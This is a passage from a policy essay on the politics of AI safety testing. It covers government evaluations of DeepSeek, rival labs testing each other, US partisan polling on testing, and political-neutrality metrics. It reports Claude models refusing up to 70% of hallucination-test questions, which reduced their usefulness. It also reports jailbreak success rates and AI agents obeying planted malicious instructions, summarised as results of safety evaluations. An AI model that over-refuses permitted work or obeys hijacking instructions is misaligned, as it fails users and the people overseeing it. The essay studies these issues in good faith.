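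- With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as frontier American ones to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.
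- An American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with few restrictions, called the evaluation a political "hit piece". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford (2025) objected that outsiders could not check the private benchmarks and that CAISI had left out open models such as Meta's Llama, which might have been just as easy to jailbreak. CAISI also looked for Chinese bias but not American bias. Hartford spends much of the essay refuting claims about spyware that CAISI's announcement did not make, and he overlooks that one of the American models tested, gpt-oss, was open. But his other objections are fair. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so the jailbreaking figures matter mostly to people who use DeepSeek's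 models in their own products.

Other researchers have since checked the finding about propaganda, or at least a closely related one. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 claims that were critical of China but grounded in fact, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests on harmless topics but only 18% of those on the critical claims. Ten of the 19 models in the study showed a drop of less than ten percentage points. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 100 questions on topics sensitive in China and found that its answers differed significantly from those of mostly Western models, though its answers on sensitive American topics did not. A version hosted by Amazon's cloud service showed no such difference on the Chinese topics, so a fair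 report has to specify which version was tested.

The cost finding did not hold for the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI tested that model in April 2026 and found it cheaper than the closest American one on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI published the result in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), though it was unwelcome to a department that had boasted about American prices. A later NIST assessment also suggested that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, might resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other open Chinese models NIST had tested.

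CAISI's methods in the V4 evaluation answer part of Hartford's criticism. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. One private test came from the ARC Prize Foundation, so CAISI did not control all the hidden questions. V4 scored 46% on that test, compared with 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks had put V4 level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with one about eight months old. Each party's selection favoured its own side, so it helps that CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

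By the rule, outsiders had good reason to take the censorship finding seriously once other researchers had found something similar. No benchmark had tested Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI in general, so they had much less reason to accept it.

### When two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings in August. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaking tests. On questions designed to test whether a model makes things up, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided many errors but made them less useful.

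Anthropic was no harsher on OpenAI. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models, but found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more willing to help with misuse. Each company reported weaknesses in its competitor and also praised it.

The exercise shows how a rival's test can be unfair by accident. In one of OpenAI's jailbreaking tests, Claude matched o3 only after the researchers accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes. A less careful competitor might have published the first score. Another test reused conversations that people had devised to break OpenAI's own models, which probably favoured Claude, since Claude may have had different weaknesses. OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions and suggested that CAISI and UK AISI could help by standardising such tests.

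Neither company needed a neutral tester to keep it honest here, but very little depended on the results. The models were already public, OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the findings came out, and no official was waiting to withdraw anything. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which discourages exaggeration but could just as easily encourage the two to go easy on each other. The temptations to exaggerate and to go easy would both be much stronger if a bad result could take a product off the market.

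### Musk's proposal

In July 2026, Elon Musk proposed that leading AI developers give one another a week or two of early access to every major release, so that "competitors can keep each other honest" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The government would step in only if a company ignored a fault that others had flagged. Musk doubts that officials who don't work at the frontier of AI can judge whether a model is ready.

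He has a point about expertise, but his condition for government action would not have settled the June dispute. Sacks thought Anthropic was ignoring a serious fault, while Anthropic thought there was none. Somebody would have had to decide who was right, and Musk's company, xAI, competes with Anthropic. He has also fought OpenAI in court, so OpenAI would have reason to doubt an alarming review from him, even an accurate one.

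In September Musk extended the idea to China. International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and leading Chinese developers to examine one another's models before release. Their incentives to exaggerate might partly cancel out, because a Chinese developer and an American one would rarely want the same company to fail. If both flagged the same fault in a Google model, their agreement would be stronger evidence than six calls from American competitors.

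Access is the greater obstacle. Two weeks with an unreleased model would let a competitor study how it behaves and perhaps train its own model on the answers. Even the members of the Frontier Model Forum share only information about threats, not unreleased models. The American government was also unlikely to approve Chinese testers. It had just barred all foreigners from Fable 5, and later in September it asked developers to keep new models from British testers.

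Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, reported that a sweeping agreement was unlikely at that month's meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Officials were discussing a more modest step. According to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026), Bessent said the two governments had talked about alerting each other to such incidents. Such a warning would also be a lead from a rival, but the country receiving it could investigate without handing over a model.

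## How far Americans already divide by party over AI testing

Few American voters have a commercial interest in which AI model fails a test, but most prefer one party to the other. If they already judge AI tests by which party a result would help, better rules may come too late to persuade them. Polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest this mostly hasn't happened yet. Large majorities in both parties want advanced models tested, and they disagree more about who should do it than about whether it should be done.

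### Support for testing

AIPI, an AI policy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026, just before the government forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Most of its questions on testing included an argument from each side. The question about government testing, for example, mentioned both the chance to catch serious risks early and the danger of slowing American AI. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) lists the answers by party.

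| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support government safety testing of AI models | 56% | 65% | 56% |
| Support a formal safety review before release | 64% | 66% | 65% |
| Prefer a required review to a voluntary one | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| Support a bill making companies run safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 69% |
| Prefer safety standards led by government to ones led by companies | 67% | 61% | 57% |
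| Support writing CAISI into law | 67% | 66% | 57% |
| *For comparison: approve of Trump as president* | 5% | 81% | 35% |

The parties are 76 points apart on Trump and at most nine points apart on testing. Even the nine-point gap could be chance. The survey had about 350 respondents from each party, and weighting made its overall margin of error about 1.36 times that of a simple random sample. The margin of error for the gap is therefore about ten points:

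1.36 × 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 352 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 342) ≈ 0.10

Groups that want regulation commission many of these polls, and some of their questions are hard to disagree with. AIPI also told people that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems, then asked whether Congress should ensure this risk is addressed, and 84% agreed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, found that 71% of Republican voters wanted mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% none, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). That is nine points more Republican support than AIPI found for a required review.

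But pollsters without a position on AI policy get similar results. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, reports that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In a Fox News poll that May, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans prioritized protecting the public interest (Fox News, 2026).

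This agreement is unusual for a question about regulation. In November 2025 the progressive group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters which of two worries about regulating AI they shared, and then asked a similar question about regulating business in general. The parties differed by nine points on the leading answer about AI and by 34 points on the leading answer about business (*National AI Toplines*, 2025).

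An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, as Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

Answers to polls about extinction depend heavily on the wording. Politico found in September that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when an earlier poll asked 3,008 registered voters whether AI was *likely* to cause human extinction, only 27% said yes (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In that poll, 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

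### Disagreement about the tester

In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 72% of respondents said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said the company that makes the system should (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Respondents could evidently choose more than one. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants outside evaluators, but "independent experts" is an easy answer because it names nobody, and a Republican and a Democrat could both choose it with very different experts in mind.

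Americans' trust in the government to test AI seems to depend partly on who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a reversal in how the parties judge the federal government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Which party has more confidence in voting machines has also changed after elections. AIPI's results fit this pattern. Republicans were somewhat more supportive than Democrats of tests by the federal government, which their own president was running, while Democrats were somewhat more supportive of making a review compulsory. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but the reversal Pew describes makes them more believable.

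Republicans who want AI tested may still object to a foreign tester such as UK AISI. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. AIPI found a much smaller gap when it asked about shared safety standards, which 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported.

Opinions of the companies have moved furthest. Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally well in 2024, but by May 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them and Republicans liked them more than before, according to The Washington Times's (2026) report on the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations. The pollster John Gerzema told Axios (2026) that all AI firms except Anthropic had "shifted to the right". This matters for testing because a voter who dislikes a company will more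 readily believe that its model is dangerous. The division isn't complete, however. Millman (2026) reports in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* that distrust of Big Tech crosses party lines.

### Leaders and their money

Trump has given his supporters a clear partisan cue. Besides making his "hoax" remark on 14 September 2026, he used social media to compare fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments, Scribner reported. The comparison groups AI risk with things that many Republicans already regard as Democratic inventions.

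Republican voters did not immediately follow him. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, compared with 80% of Democrats. Only 28% of Republicans thought Trump did the same. Among Republicans, 77% approved of him as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure. Two days is too short to judge whether he has changed his supporters' minds, and the 42% who weren't sure are probably the easiest for him to persuade.

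Other Republican leaders disagree with him about regulation. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, helped defeat the ban because it would have overridden her state's protections for musicians and children (*Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda*, 2026). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senator Ted Budd has asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research, and Republicans have joined Democrats in sponsoring or drafting testing bills.

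Democrats mostly support regulation, but many wanted to wait until after the midterms to pass any, and they have resisted federal rules weaker than state rules. A party can therefore support testing but still block a testing bill, because it objects to other provisions or doesn't want the other party to get the credit.

Groups on both sides of the regulation debate also spend money on both parties. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Each group has separate committees for Republican and Democratic candidates. POLITICO's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026)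 suggests that the money could embarrass the candidates it supports, because many voters distrust the industry. Spending on both parties gives each company a reason to keep the issue from becoming partisan, since a company that helps only one party will suffer when the other wins.

Voters had not settled on a party to trust with AI by the autumn. Three polls within about two weeks disagreed:

- A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead on handling AI, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.
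- Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gave Democrats a lead of 42% to 29%. Another 16% had no opinion, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the other six issues.
- AP-NORC offered "neither" as an answer, and 39% chose it. Democrats got 23% and Republicans 21%. Only about half of each party's own supporters preferred it on AI, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

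Democrats then won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, which lets them start investigations and block nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI drove only 1% of votes, the lowest share of any issue in the firm's post-election survey. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

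A crackdown could bring neutral testing rules, but it could also mean committee chairs demanding tests from the companies their voters dislike. If Democrats investigated xAI but not Anthropic, they would repeat, with the parties reversed, what Andrew Bailey did when he wrote to Google and Microsoft but not to xAI.

### The order against "woke AI"

One federal demand for AI testing is openly about politics. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful when asked for facts and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these rules, the vendor may have to pay for removing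 the model.

The order did not define a score for neutrality or a pass mark. In December 2025 the government said it would make vendors measure political bias, but companies have been free to design much of the measurement themselves. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* criticises the tests that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have built. The companies keep much of the method private, consider only a left–right slant, don't ask people to rate the answers and don't rigorously define words such as "bias".

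Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies to resist the order because he thought the government was using its power to influence political speech. The order can be defended on the grounds that buyers normally decide what to buy, and there is evidence for its complaint, since most models' default answers do please liberals more. It is harder to defend as a neutral standard, because it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and offers no conservative example. Companies can therefore guess which slant will lose them a contract.

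Democrats have their own bias test in mind because they worry that models reproduce racial and gender prejudice from their training text. Researchers have found such bias in AI summaries of political news. Each party would probably call the other's test ideological.

### Neutrality as approval from both sides

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* gives an exact definition of neutrality based on approval from both sides. Its researchers took 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as abortion and gun control, and divided the participants by their position on each issue. Participants rated AI responses without knowing which model had written them. The neutral response is then found in two steps:

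1. Discard any response if another one wins more approval from one side without losing any from the other. The responses that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier.
2. From those, choose the response with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

Responses with one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs did best most often. The two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. People liked them almost as much as responses that argued for their own side, with approval less than 10% lower on average. By this measure, refusing to answer isn't automatically neutral, because a response with no slant can still disappoint everyone.

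The same method could help to choose an evaluator. Suppose a pollster described four possible testers to voters and got these (invented) approval ratings:

| Tester | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private evaluator | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Government office | 35% | 65% | 30 points |
| University laboratory | 45% | 45% | None |
| Panel chosen by both parties | 60% | 56% | 4 points |

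The university laboratory has the smallest gap, but both parties prefer the panel to it, so the first step eliminates the laboratory and the second selects the panel.

An evaluator's findings should not depend on whether people approve of them. The study's questions were deliberately about values ("do you favor carbon taxes?") rather than disputed facts, such as whether the climate is changing. Whether a model can write a working cyberattack is a question of fact, and an evaluator who wanted equal approval for the answer would have a reason to soften it. Voters could reasonably approve the tester, the rules and the acceptable level of risk, provided they do so before anyone sees a result.

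Party may also be the wrong way to divide people. Critics of METR object partly to its belief that AI could escape human control, and people in both parties share that belief. The definition applies to any two opposing groups, so a pollster could compare people who fear an AI catastrophe with people who find the idea absurd.

### Calling the source partisan

Politicians can attack a tester much faster than anyone can build approval for it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) measured how such an attack affects a chatbot's ability to persuade. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT then tried to change each person's mind in a three-round conversation.

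Beforehand, some people read nothing, and some read that chatbots can have biases that AI companies try to correct. Others read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Democrats saw him with Trump, and Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi.

| What people read first | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken view (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
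|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| Skewed data | 0.93 | 23% |
| Skewed data, plus Altman's politics and photograph | 0.86 | 28% |

The strong warning also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34% to 22%. It worked on both parties, with no significant difference between them. People who read the warning wrote and argued more, so they were resisting the chatbot rather than ignoring it.

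An accusation of partisanship would probably hurt an AI evaluator too, though the effect may be larger or smaller. In the experiment, ChatGPT was openly arguing about economics, while an evaluator reports a measurement that most readers can't judge for themselves. Those readers may rely more on their opinion of the source, so the accusation could do more damage. But a well-known evaluator could answer its critics, whereas nobody answered the warnings in the experiment. The experiment also didn't show whether the effect lasts.

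Still, ChatGPT kept more than 70% of its persuasive effect after the strongest attack. People who had read the attack argued back, so an evaluator accused of bias should expect objections to particular findings and be ready to publish the evidence for each one.

### How firm the division is

Voters have not yet divided by party over whether to test AI, but their agreement is broad rather than strong. The issue drives only 1% of votes, so people have little reason to check whether their opinion matches their party's. They could quickly learn their party's position if Trump kept calling the danger a hoax or if Democrats made testing part of a campaign against his allies in the industry.

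The best evidence of a change comes from asking the same people the same question twice, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania did with 1,241 people in spring and summer 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53% to 58% among Republicans and from 77% to 80% among Democrats. The overall rise could be chance, but the results give no sign that the parties were moving apart. Both surveys came before the "hoax" remark, so the next one will be more informative.

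A wider gap on that question would be ambiguous, because the answers also reflect people's views of the president. The gap on whether testing should be compulsory, which was eight points in June 2026, is a better sign of partisan capture. If it grew towards the 34 points that separate the parties on regulating business, partisan capture would be well under way. The evidence would be even clearer if the parties swapped positions after the White House changed hands.

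Pollsters could also look for capture directly by describing the same failed safety test to all respondents, but telling half that the model was Anthropic's Claude and half that it was xAI's Grok. If Republicans believed the result mainly when Claude failed and Democrats mainly when Grok did, that would be capture, even if large majorities of both parties still said they supported testing.
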